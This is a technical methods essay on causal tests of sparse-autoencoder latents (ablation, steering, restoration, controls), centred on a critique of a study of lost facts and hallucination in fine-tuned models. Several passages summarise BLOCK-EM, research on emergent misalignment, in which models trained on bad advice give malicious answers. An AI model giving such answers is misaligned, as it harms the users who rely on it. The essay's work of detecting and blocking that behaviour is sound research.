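Here $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $s$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. Steering tests whether the direction can change the answer at all. With $c = -1$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $s = 10$, it subtracts $4d$ and gives $(0.6, -2.2)$. The latent contributed only $2d$, so this step removes its contribution and then subtracts another $2d$. The result would require an activation of $-2$, but the SAE never produces negative activations.

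Steering also moves tokens on which the latent was inactive. For a token at $(1, 2)$ with $z = 0$, ablation changes nothing, while subtracting $4d$ moves it to $(-1.4, -1.2)$. If steering restores an answer and ablation doesn't, the direction can influence recall, but there is no evidence that the latent's activity caused the error.

Restoration sets the latent in the damaged model to its value in a healthy one:

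$$h' = h + (z^{\text{healthy}} - z)\,d.$$

In a hallucination study, the known-only model can serve as the healthy model and the unknown-only model as the damaged one. Both receive the same question, and the experimenter compares the latent's values at the same token. If the healthy value is 0.8, substituting it changes the example vector to $(2.28, 0.04)$. This substitution tests whether the change in the latent accounts for the error. It works for latents that fine-tuning weakened or strengthened, and it keeps the latent within its normal range.

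Restoring one latent may achieve little if fine-tuning shifted hundreds of them slightly. If the latent stands for the answer itself in the healthy model, such as "Italy", copying its value into the damaged model supplies the answer but reveals little about why the damaged model lost it. The two models also become hard to compare once they generate different words, so it is safer to give both the reference answer and measure the probability that the damaged model assigns to it, with and without restoration.

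It makes sense to restore the whole vector before testing single latents. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, the side effect of bad-advice training that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-4o. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they replaced the misaligned model's vector at layer 20 of 32 with the base model's vector for every generated token. This removed the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. The fault was already present in the vector at layer 20, though this result doesn't identify the latents responsible. If the same replacement at the middle layer of a hallucinating model recovered few answers, restoring single latents there would be unlikely to do better. If it recovered 1,000 answers and restoring one latent recovered 100, that latent would account for about a tenth of what the layer can recover.

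Accuracy alone is a coarse measure of these effects. Makelov and colleagues measure the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong names, because this also reveals components that have a consistent effect without deciding the answer. In their task, the difference was about 3.3 on average in favor of the right name. Removing a component that contributed 0.5 would change few answers but would clearly reduce the difference.

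### Necessity and sufficiency

A latent is necessary for an error if removing its contribution removes the error. It is sufficient if adding its contribution produces the error in a model that doesn't otherwise make it. Suppose either of two latents can change the model's answer from "Italy" to "Greece" on its own. Each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because ablating one leaves the other in place. If the answer changes only when both latents contribute, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

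An ablation with little effect is therefore hard to interpret. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), three to five of several hundred latents in models trained on modular arithmetic closely tracked task-relevant quantities, such as the number of marked tokens, but setting them to zero barely lowered accuracy at any stage of training. The paper concludes that these latents do not contribute causally to the computation. However, accuracy would also hold up if the model had a redundant copy of the signal or if later layers compensated for the loss, so the safer conclusion is that the model can do without these latents.

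Both properties also come in degrees. Makelov and colleagues measure them for a whole SAE reconstruction. Let $L$ be the average lead of the right answer, $\bar h$ the average activation and $e = h - \hat h$ the reconstruction error. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat h)}{L(h)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L(\bar h + e) - L(\bar h)|}{|L(h) - L(\bar h)|}.$$

Suppose the lead is normally 3.3, but falls to 2.64 when the model gets only the reconstruction and to 0.3 when it gets only the average activation. Sufficiency is then about 0.8. If the average plus the error gives a lead of 0.9, necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$, so the error term carries some of the information the model uses. A similar check works for the unknown-only model. If it stops answering "Greece" when it gets only the reconstruction, part of the cause is in the error, which no latent can represent.

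If a latent drives hallucination, ablating it or steering against it should repair answers in the damaged model, and adding it to the healthy model should induce errors. Repair alone is not enough evidence, because the intervention could strengthen recall in general and make up for damage elsewhere in the model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered only models that were already damaged, so they tested only repair.

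Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested both sides. They took the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most during fine-tuning. They steered the base model with each latent at a strength of 0.7 in the harmful direction, and the misaligned model at 0.4 in the opposite one. The score for each latent was

$$\big[\text{misaligned}(\text{base, steered}) - \text{misaligned}(\text{base})\big] + \big[\text{misaligned}(\text{damaged}) - \text{misaligned}(\text{damaged, steered})\big],$$

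where "misaligned" is the share of prompts that get a misaligned answer. They kept the 40 best latents from each group, tuned the strength for each one, and chose a final set of 20. Because the score is a sum, a latent that repairs well can rank high without inducing anything. They describe an optional filter that requires some effect on both sides.

Induction is strong evidence in their setting because a healthy model rarely gives malicious answers by accident, and the base model gave none on their test prompts. Inducing factual errors is weaker evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong and almost any strong steering will lower a healthy model's accuracy. A hallucination study should therefore check whether the steered known-only model makes the same mistakes as the unknown-only model. If both place Milan in Greece, the latent has reproduced the fault, but if the steered model places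 Milan in Peru, steering may only have disrupted it. The study can measure the share of the unknown-only model's wrong answers that the steered model reproduces, and compare it with the share under control latents.

### Ablation during fine-tuning

Ablating the latent throughout fine-tuning can show whether it was necessary for training to produce the hallucinations, which interventions on a finished model can't. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* to control what models learn from ambiguous data. They ablated latents that represented an unwanted concept while the model trained. In one task, gender was a misleading cue that fit the training examples, and with the ablation the model no longer relied on it. In another, the model saw two multiple-choice questions and had to learn which one to answer,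 and the method succeeded in 12 of 16 versions. A companion abstract, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports success in 13 of 17 cases and much worse results from ablating random latents.

For hallucinations, the experimenter would train the model on unknown facts and subtract $z\,d$ from the residual stream at every training step, then test the finished model without the ablation. If it hallucinates as much as before, the latent isn't necessary for training to cause the damage, though it may contribute when it isn't ablated. If it hallucinates less, the ablation may only have slowed learning. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do little harm until the model learns them, so a fair comparison uses checkpoints that have learned the same number of unknown facts.

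Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a softer version, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever one of their 20 latents moved beyond its base-model activation in the harmful direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A penalty 100 times stronger lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Penalising random latents, or those whose activation had changed most, reduced misalignment partly or not at all.

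With more training epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. A new search found other latents at the same layer that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these together with the original latents kept misalignment lower. The original latents were an important route to the behaviour in short training but were not strictly necessary. Since the *MoRFI* runs lasted up to 50 epochs, a similar test for hallucinations should cover the whole run.

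### Silent latents and reversed signs

An intervention can also fail because of how the experimenter carries it out. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined this with a toy model that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the latent whose direction matched the feature best, gave the model inputs containing only that feature, and ablated the latent. The result is the ablation specificity:

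$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in the target feature's output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

A specificity near 1 means that ablation affects the target no more than anything else. The median was 168.8 in a well-trained SAE and zero in a deliberately poor one, where 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active in 500 samples containing the feature. A zero can therefore mean either that the latent was active but irrelevant or that it was inactive, so ablation had nothing to remove. To distinguish these cases, Bal reports how often each latent was active along with its specificity.

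In a hallucination study, specificity could be the drop in the lead of "Greece" over "Italy" for Milan, divided by the average change in the corresponding lead on questions the model still answers correctly. A drop of 0.8 and an average change of 0.02 give a specificity of 40, but so do a drop of 0.0008 and an average change of 0.00002. The ablation has practically no effect in the second case, so the drop itself belongs in the results too.

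Bal's first steering test contained a sign error. The matching step ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so it treated a latent pointing exactly away from the feature as a perfect match. The steering code always pushed in the positive direction, so in a check on a model whose latent pointed the opposite way, it drove the output below zero, where the final cut-off removed it. The measured effect was 0.0, although pushing the other way gave a positive effect. An experimenter who steers in only one direction could easily discard a useful latent for the same reason.

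Correcting the sign revealed latents that failed the ablation test but passed the steering test. The toy model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for each pair. The latent was active for one feature and always inactive for the other. Ablating the latent had no effect on the second feature, but steering in the negative direction worked, with a specificity of up to 310. In a fine-tuned model, steering with a latent like this could restore answers to questions on which it was never active.

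It is unclear how often matched latents are inactive. Bal reports in the abstract that 77% of the features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90 had inactive latents. In the main text, however, the 77% is 17 of all 22 matched features, and Bal mentions only one of the 17 as passing the threshold. In a later rerun, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and 3 of them had matched latents that were never active. A test on GPT-2 Small covered 83 concepts, but only 7 passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the 7 had a latent that was never active, and the median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models, but checking whether a latent is active takes almost no effort.

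### Controls

Steering with a random direction of the same length, at the same tokens, tests whether any change of that size would correct wrong answers. If so, random directions would correct about as many as the candidate. This control is lenient because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction the model uses. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that, in three language models, SAE directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks at strengths where random directions of the same size did not. A candidate may therefore do better than random directions only because the model is sensitive to it, as it is to many latents. The same problem arises when trying to induce wrong answers in a healthy model, since an irrelevant SAE direction could lower accuracy much more than a random one.

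Other latents make a stricter comparison if they are active as often and as strongly as the candidate. Ablating a latent that is active on one question in a thousand can hardly change accuracy, so almost any frequently active latent would look better. Choosing controls whose activation shows no trend doesn't solve this, since a latent that is almost never active shows no trend either. If the candidate has no special role in hallucination, ablating well-matched latents will restore as many correct answers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this a formal rule for a physics model, calling a latent causal only if its effect is large enough, specific to the target concept and greater than the effects of matched controls.

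The controls also need as thorough a search as the candidates. Suppose every direction is useless and changes 5% of the 10,461 development answers in *MoRFI*, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse. The net gain then has a standard deviation of about 23 questions. Steering 421 candidates both positively and negatively takes 842 trials. If the trials are independent, the best would gain about 74 questions by luck, roughly twice the 35 or so gained by the best of ten controls. With the same number of controls as candidates and the same choice of strengths, the two best results would be about equal.

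Comparing the latent with a difference-in-means vector tests whether the SAE was worth using. This vector is the average activation of the unknown-only model minus that of the known-only model, and computing it requires no SAE. If the latent only reflects the general difference between the models, subtracting the vector, scaled to the same length, will restore at least as many answers as subtracting the latent's direction. In that case the latent may still contribute to the errors, but there is no evidence that it isolates an important part of the cause.

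Testing many strengths helps distinguish a real effect from a lucky setting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested strengths up to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, which gives 15 chances of a good result in each direction. If a direction counteracts the fault, accuracy should rise gradually with strength, peak, and fall once steering disrupts the model. Near zero strength, the curve's slope should match the gradient that Guo and colleagues use to predict the effects of interventions. If the effect is accidental, the curve is more likely to have an isolated peak, or to rise in both directions with no clear pattern.

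Such curves can also show that a latent's label is wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested latents labeled as representing statements such as "as an AI". When the researchers varied the steering, Qwen3 1.7B switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma 2 2B began to write as "we". They would have missed these changes if they had steered only at a single typical strength.

The final measurement needs questions that were not used to choose the latent, its sign or its strength. If the gain was luck, it will shrink to about zero on new questions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose their latents on 44 prompts and tested them on 29 others. Blocking worked on both sets but better on the first, which is the usual effect of selection. A random split of factual questions puts the same topics in both halves, so a direction that just makes country names more likely would pass. Choosing the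 latent on questions about countries and testing it on questions about schools would expose this.

An intervention that reduces hallucinations can also make the model worse at unrelated tasks, so the experimenter should test those too. On the original questions, the experimenter should count repaired and broken answers separately, because 300 repaired and 280 broken appear as a net gain of only 20. The tests should also include ordinary text and longer answers, since it is hard to tell from a one-word answer whether the model still writes coherently. Ustaomeroglu and Qu rejected any intervention strength at which more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

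### Checklist

1. Restore the whole vector from the healthy model to check that the chosen layer can recover the answers.
2. Record how often the latent is active on the test questions.
3. Ablate the latent with the reconstruction error kept, then restore its healthy value.
4. Steer in both directions at many strengths.
5. Look for repaired answers in the damaged model, and for the damaged model's own mistakes in the healthy one.
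6. Run the same search on an equal number of matched latents, and compare with random directions and the difference in means.
7. Fix the latent, sign and strength before using the test set.
8. Report repaired answers, broken answers and performance on unrelated tasks.
9. If resources allow, ablate the latent during fine-tuning and compare models that have learned equally many unknown facts.

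## Worked case: recovering lost facts in three fine-tuned models

*MoRFI*, by Dimakopoulos and colleagues, steered the damaged models along each of the latents whose activation follows the share of unknown facts. Some of these latents gained several hundred correct answers when steered, and most of the gain held up on new questions, so a lucky selection doesn't explain it. It is much less clear what the steering repaired, because in two of the three models the best direction is opposite to the one that would undo the effect of fine-tuning.

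### The steering search

The damaged model in each case is the unknown-only model after 50 epochs, the least accurate checkpoint. The researchers steered it after the middle layer. They measured steering strength in units of $s$, the typical vector length on the Alpaca instructions, so that a given strength pushes every model by a comparable amount.

Their Algorithm 2 searches in three stages:

1. Steer with every candidate at a strength of 0.4, answer all the development questions, and drop the candidates that don't beat the unsteered model.
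2. Take the best 40 and try each at fifteen strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75.
3. Rank these by their accuracy at the best strength and keep the top ten.

They ran this separately for rising and falling latents (those whose activation rises or falls with the share of unknown facts) and for upward and downward pushes, which gives four lists per model. For Llama, the 421 candidates required 842 screening runs, and the grid search could add as many as 2,400 more.

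Screening at a single strength, 0.4, saves a lot of computing but can miss useful latents. Mistral latent 7859 had a relative gain of only 13.0% at 0.4 but 39.8% at 0.75, the best result for that model. Its real peak may lie at a higher strength, because the grid stops at 0.75. Llama latent 10405 worked best at 0.15. A latent that helps at 0.15 but does harm at 0.4 would never reach the grid search.

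Steering rarely helped in some groups. The researchers ran a second search for latents that follow the number of training epochs. One of the four Llama lists from this search has only four entries because no other candidate in that group beat the unsteered model.

### The size of the gains

The best latent for each model gave these results on the development questions:

| Model | Best latent | Unsteered | Steered | Known-only model | Share of the gap closed |
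|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21682 | 17.8% | 23.8% | 35.5% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5105 | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7859 | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues report relative gains of 33.4%, 19.0% and 39.8% for these three latents. In absolute terms, the gains are 6.0, 3.6 and 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 620, 380 and 650 more correct answers out of 10,461. These are large effects for a single fixed vector, but each steered model still trails the known-only model, by 11.7 points for Llama, 13.3 for Gemma and 10.0 for Mistral.

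No intervention of this kind may be able to close all of the remaining gap. The regression by Gekhman and colleagues suggested that nearly half of such a gap is the missing benefit of training on known examples, and these interventions can only restore facts that the damaged model lost.

### Which answers came back

A higher score could come from restored facts or from better guesses. To tell them apart, the researchers compared the newly correct answers with those of the known-only model. Let $G$ be the set of questions that the damaged model gets right only when steered, and $K$ the set that the known-only model gets right. Their recovery measure is

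$$R_K = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|G|}.$$

For the twelve latents at the top of their lists, $R_K$ lies between 69% and 85%. The main text and the formula in the appendix define $R_K$ as the share of the new correct answers that the known-only model also had. The caption of the main results table incorrectly describes it as the share of lost facts that steering restored.

The caption's reading of $R_K$ is also hard to reconcile with the results. Llama latent 27191 has an $R_K$ of 69% but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Restoring 69% of a 17.7-point loss would have added 12.2 points. To end up with a gain of 1.3, steering would also have had to make nearly 11 points' worth of correct answers wrong, over half of everything the model got right.

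The share of lost facts restored is much lower than $R_K$. The damaged Llama model gets at least 1,850 questions wrong that the known-only model gets right. Steering with latent 21682 added about 620 correct answers net, with an $R_K$ of 70%. If steering broke no correct answers, about 440 of the new ones were answers the known-only model had, which is at most 24% of the lost answers. But steering will have broken some answers and repaired more than 620, and the true share can't be calculated from net accuracy without knowing how many it broke and repaired.

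An $R_K$ of 70% is well above chance. The damaged Llama model gets 82.2% of the questions wrong, and the known-only model answers between 22% and 43% of those correctly, depending on how much the two models' correct answers overlap. If new correct answers were scattered at random over the damaged model's errors, $R_K$ would therefore fall in that range.

Random scatter is a weak comparison, though, because questions vary in difficulty, and both the known-only model and guessing are most accurate on the easy ones.

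### Common country names

The gains are concentrated in a few kinds of question. Of the twelve relations in the dataset, three supply between 49% and 60% of the recovered answers for the best latents:

| Best latent | Country | Country of origin | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 21682 | 15.4% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 5105 | 25.0% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7859 | 14.3% | 38.6% | 7.0% |

Country questions have few possible answers, and some are much more common than others. A direction that made the model say "United States" more often could therefore raise accuracy without restoring any facts. As an invented example, suppose the damaged model gets 600 of 1,000 country questions wrong, and steering switches 250 of those wrong answers to "United States", which is correct for 30% of them. The model gains 75 correct answers, or 7.5 points. If the known-only model knows 80% of the American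 places, about 60 of the 75 count as recovered and $R_K$ is 80%, because the measure can't distinguish guessing a common answer more often from real recall.

There are two reasons to doubt that such a shift explains the whole improvement. First, capitals differ from country to country, so favouring a common answer would help very little on the capital questions, yet these improved too. Second, real recovery should also be concentrated in the country questions. The Gemma base model, for example, answered most of these correctly, so there were more facts to lose and recover.

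Steering may still improve answers to the country questions by making the model give common country names more often, rather than by recovering facts. These questions supply 36% of the recovered answers for the best Llama latent and 53% for the best Mistral one if country of origin is included. The three printed examples, one per model, don't help rule this out because they are all country questions. Counting how often the model gives each country's name, with and without steering, would settle most of the question. Accuracy on places in rarely named countries should rise if the gain is real recall and fall if it comes from a preference for common names.

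Labels cannot replace this test because they don't show which way to push a latent. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, associates Llama latent 10007 with geographic locations and regions, and latent 20649 with locations, cities and countries. Both restored country answers, but one did so when pushed up and the other when pushed down.

### Held-out questions and earlier checkpoints

To check that they had not just selected settings that did well by chance, Dimakopoulos and colleagues kept the strengths fitted on the development questions and ran each setting once on the 10,481 test questions. Accuracy rose in 71 of the 72 combinations of the twelve latents and six training lengths. The exception was Gemma latent 18360 at early stopping, where accuracy fell by 0.5% in relative terms. Its change on the development questions had also been close to zero.

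At 50 epochs, the four latents for each model gave these average relative gains:

| Model | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.8% | 31.3% |

Gemma lost more than a quarter of its gain, which suggests that selection had inflated the original figure. The gains for the other two models hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence that the effects are real properties of the directions. But the test questions come from the same twelve relations, so a preference for common country names would also pass this check.

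The same latents also improved accuracy at early stopping, before the tenth epoch, though by less than at 50 epochs. For Llama latent 21682, the relative gain was 8.0% at early stopping and grew towards 33.4% with further training. At early stopping, accuracy rose smoothly with strength to a single peak and then fell, as expected if a direction affects recall.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this growth as evidence of a continuous effect that training strengthens. The growth fits a repair, since there is more damage to repair after 50 epochs. Part of it is arithmetic, because the same number of extra correct answers is a larger relative gain when the starting accuracy is lower.

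The early gain is somewhat hard to explain as repair. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts still answered nearly all the HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping. If the *MoRFI* models were similar, they had little forgetting to undo at that point, and latent 21682 may partly help with short factual questions in general. Steering the known-only model with this latent would test that. Accuracy should rise if the latent helps generally, and stay the same or fall if it only repairs forgetting.

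### The composite direction and difference in means

A single latent is only worth searching for if it does better than the overall difference between the two models. Dimakopoulos and colleagues built that overall difference from the SAE. For each latent they took its average activation in the unknown-only model minus its average in the known-only model, and added up the decoder directions with these differences as weights:

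$$\delta_u = \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{\,100\%} - \bar z_k^{\,0\%}\right) d_k.$$

Subtracting this composite direction from the residual stream raised accuracy in all three damaged models, and adding it lowered accuracy. Both results would be expected if fine-tuning had harmed the models by moving their activations along $\delta_u$. The best single latents mostly did considerably better than the composite, and the researchers conclude that the useful signal is concentrated in a few latents, while the rest of the composite dilutes or counteracts it.

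That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favored the single latents. Each was selected from hundreds for its effect on accuracy, while the composite is one vector fixed in advance by the activations. The best of several hundred vectors would probably beat the composite even if the useful signal were spread over many latents. A fairer comparison would use a composite of, say, the 20 latents with the largest trends, selected without using their steering results.

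*MoRFI* also examines whether the monotonic trend test justifies training on seven mixtures, since ranking latents by difference in means needs only the two extreme models. Equally long lists from the two methods shared between 18% (rising latents in Llama) and 41% (rising latents in Gemma) of their latents. The trend test had dropped many latents that differed greatly between the extremes but changed erratically in between.

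The steering comparison tested latents that ranked near the top by difference in means but that *MoRFI* had rejected. It took 40 rising and 40 falling latents from each model and pushed each one up and down at a strength of 0.4, for 480 evaluations. Most of these latents made the model worse, as the low success rates of 11%, 24% and 33% implied. The average effect was negative in 11 of the 12 groups of 40. *MoRFI*'s best latent also beat the best rejected one at the same strength in 11 of the 12 groups. The exception was a near tie in Llama, with 7.2% for *MoRFI*'s latent and 7.3% for the rejected one.

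So latents that change erratically across the mixtures do seem to be worse candidates. The comparison is weaker evidence about the ranking methods themselves, because it leaves out every latent that both methods chose. Seven of the twelve top latents in *MoRFI* were also on the difference-in-means lists, so an experimenter with only two fine-tuned models would have found them by steering with each latent on those lists in turn. Using all seven mixtures helped most for Gemma, where the difference-in-means list missed three of the four top latents.

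The comparison also sets the best of 160 to 713 candidates against the best of 40. The share of *MoRFI*'s own candidates that improved accuracy at 0.4 would be more informative. If that share were around 11% for Llama as well, the trend test would have added little beyond a longer list to choose from.

### Pushing latents the wrong way

The simplest account of the damage is that fine-tuning moved certain latents too far and that moving them back restores the answers. It predicts that pushing a rising latent down should help, and so should pushing a falling latent up. Pushes that carry the change further should do harm. The best relative gain for each combination was:

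| Model | Rising, pushed down | Falling, pushed up | Rising, pushed up | Falling, pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 7.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.5% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39.2% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 39.8% |

In Gemma, the two combinations that reverse the change did best. In Llama and Mistral, the largest gain came from pushing a falling latent further down. This hardly matters for Mistral, where that latent's lead over the best reversing latent is about ten questions. The Llama result is harder to dismiss, although it depends on one latent, 21682. The next two latents in the same list gave gains of 11.6% and 3.8%, whereas even the tenth latent in the list of falling Llama latents pushed up gave a gain of 10.2%.

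Dimakopoulos and colleagues instead say that suppressing latents mostly works better than amplifying them, and suggest that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes some latents too active. That fits the rising latents, but it can't explain why suppressing a latent that fine-tuning had already weakened would help. Suppression also didn't work better in Gemma, where the best latent was one they amplified.

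Some of the odd results arise because a latent can have opposite trends in the search across mixtures and the search across training lengths. They note that four Llama latents (27191, 30382, 2378 and 31426) turned up in both searches, and they take this as a sign of a shared signal, but all four have opposite trends in the two. Latent 27191, for example, rises with the share of unknown facts and falls with longer training, and pushing it up helps. That push undoes an effect of long training, so it seems to be in the wrong direction only when judged by the trend across mixtures. Mistral latent 41844, which gave the best result of the rising latents that were pushed up, behaves the same way.

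This doesn't help with Llama latent 21682 or Mistral latent 7859, which are not among the top latents for training length. Several other explanations would fit them:

- The fall may have been harmless or even useful. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, and it could have weakened a latent that gets in the way of recall while other changes did the damage.
- The push may have little to do with the latent. A latent that has fallen has little activation left to remove, and the SAE never produces negative activations. Most of a long downward push therefore moves the vector into a region the latent doesn't describe, where it could strengthen some other property that the model represents in the opposite direction. Bal's toy model stored pairs of features in this way.
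- The effect may come from the length of the push. The best push for latent 21682 has a length of 7.8, and a typical Llama activation vector has a length of about 11. If the two are at right angles, the sum has a length of about 13.6. The next LayerNorm then scales everything else in the vector down by about 18%. Any direction would do that at this strength.

Ablating latent 21682 in the damaged model would test the first explanation, because removing what is left of a harmful latent should help. If ablation did nothing and steering still worked, the second would be more likely. Random directions of length 7.8 would test the third.

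### Pushes larger than the damage

The pushes are also too large to simply reverse the shift in average activations between the known-only and unknown-only models. In Llama, that shift has a length of 2.03 at the middle layer, while the pushes along the top four latents have lengths between 3.9 and 7.8. Across all three models, the pushes were 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the entire shift. These ratios understate the mismatch, because only part of the shift lies along any single latent's direction. If the shift in Llama had a cosine of 0.3 with a latent's direction, its component along that direction would be 0.6, and a push of 7.8 would be about thirteen times as large.

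Dimakopoulos and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the unit of strength, because they measured $s$ on Alpaca and activations on the factual questions have a different scale. This can't be the full reason, because the grid search chose the strength by accuracy on the factual questions. A strength of about 0.2 would have matched the length of the shift in each of the three models. The grid included 0.2 and several smaller values, but larger pushes gave higher accuracy for the twelve top latents.

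The steered model answers more questions correctly, even though its activations resemble neither those of the known-only model nor those of the unsteered one. Their other, more interesting suggestion is that the later layers tolerate a range of states at the middle layer and move them towards similar outputs, from which the model can still read out its facts. They speculate that, geometrically, the workable states form a curved surface and each good latent points roughly along it. They leave both ideas, and a direct measurement of the overshoot, to future work.

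Tolerance would explain why an oversized push doesn't wreck the model, but not why the push has to be oversized. If the damage were a shift of 2.03, a push of the right size in the right direction should have been enough, and one three times as long should have created a new error in the opposite direction. The results better fit the idea that the push compensates for the damage by some other route. In that case, the push's success wouldn't show that a shift in this direction caused the damage.

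A natural follow-up would be to restore latent 21682 to its value in the known-only model, which leaves no strength to tune. If that recovered a good part of the 620 answers, the case that the latent is part of the damage would be much stronger. On the simple account, restoring it would mean pushing the latent up, while the push that worked was down.

### The control latents

Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared their top latents with ten control latents per search, chosen by their Algorithm 3. The algorithm averages each latent's activation over questions and training lengths, removes every latent with a significant trend across the mixtures, and selects the ten remaining latents whose activation differs least between the two extreme models. Steering with these controls produced much smaller gains than steering with the top latents. Dimakopoulos and colleagues describe the controls' effect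 inconsistently, as mostly highly negative in the text but negligible in the caption of the Llama figure.

Choosing control latents for minimal change unintentionally favors latents that are never active. Their activation is zero in all seven mixtures, so they show no trend or change, and the algorithm ranks them ahead of every active latent. The controls may therefore include many latents that are inactive on factual questions. Steering along an inactive latent still affects the model, but the model may hardly use that direction for these questions, which makes the control easy to outperform.

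Another problem is that the top latents were selected from hundreds of candidates, each with a strength chosen from fifteen, while no one searched hundreds of controls for the best one. Still, latent 21682 gained 620 questions. If 842 useless directions each changed 5% of the answers, the best of them would gain only about 74 by chance. Noise alone therefore does not plausibly explain the results at the top of the lists.

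Chance could plausibly explain the result at the bottom of the list. Pushing down the tenth of the rising Llama latents produced a gain of 1.07%, or 20 questions, which is less than one standard deviation under the same assumptions. A list of ten "impactful" latents can therefore include both strong effects and effects that a repeat of the experiment would probably not find.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera calls current practice "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes a remedy that applies to this kind of search. The method accumulates evidence for each latent from paired runs with and without ablation. It limits the expected share of false discoveries across the whole dictionary, however strongly the latents depend on one another, and experimenters can stop collecting data at any point without invalidating the result. It tests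 whether a latent is necessary, so *MoRFI* would need an ablation stage to use the method unchanged.

The other objection is that real but unspecific effects may be common among SAE directions, and better statistics would not answer it. The 480 trials of rejected latents give some idea of how common these effects are. The rejected latents are active and changed considerably during fine-tuning, so they are more similar to the top latents than the ten controls are. At a strength of 0.4, one rejected latent in Llama gained 17.2% and one in Mistral gained 20.8%, while the best *MoRFI* latents gained 27.6% and 35.4%.

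The advantage is real but smaller than the comparison with the ten controls suggests, and it would probably shrink further if someone searched 421 rejected Llama latents instead of 80. The missing experiment is a full run of Algorithm 2 on an equally large random set of latents that are as active as the candidates.

### Stored but inaccessible facts

Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that forgetting in these models reflects disrupted access to facts rather than their erasure, but caution that steering doesn't establish the mechanism of forgetting. The abstract in the programme of COLM 2026, which accepted the paper, likewise describes the findings only as "consistent with" disrupted retrieval and the method as "partially recovering lost knowledge".

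The restored answers support the conclusion that those facts were still in the models' weights, except for any answers produced by a preference for common names. A fixed vector with a few thousand entries can't contain hundreds of separate facts about places and people, so it can't have supplied them. For the 62–79% of the gap that remained, the experiment can't distinguish facts that are gone from facts that need a different intervention to recover.

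No independent replication of *MoRFI* appears to have come out by early October 2026. A study from that month supports the same general conclusion by a different method. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, start from a small associative memory in which the keys share a common component:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\beta}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\beta}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that all keys have in common, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\beta$ sets the balance. When the model trains on new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at a rate of approximately

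$$\dot h_a = -\beta\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$, so all the old facts move together. If the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, the common shift favours that part, and old facts with answers elsewhere lose out. Their positions relative to one another hardly change, which is why the facts survive.

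The interference account of Kaplan and colleagues doesn't explain how a single direction can recover old facts, because the pushes it describes are too random for one direction to reverse. A common shift explains the recovery, since one direction can reverse it.

Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They tracked facts the model could already state, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers never began with the same token as a tracked answer. In one version, the new facts assigned real companies, cities and languages at random to invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as training continued, although no old fact appeared in the data, and later declined slowly. In the other version, the new facts named the manufacturers of real products, and recall of the old facts never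 recovered. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful to the model and training never reverses it.

They then edited the weights by subtracting the top singular component from the update to each weight matrix in the transformer blocks. This component is roughly the direction along which the matrix had changed most. The edit restored most of the old facts in the product version and left only the slow decline in the other. Subtracting a random matrix of the same form and size changed nothing. The edited model also lost some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

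This is stronger evidence than the steering results because the weight update determines which direction to remove, so nobody had to choose the best of hundreds of trials, and because the control is the same size as the intervention. But the evidence is narrower in other ways. It comes from one pre-trained model, and the edit changes all the matrices at once, so it doesn't identify a direction in the activations of any single layer. The researchers add that their two kinds of new facts differ in more than the hints they give.

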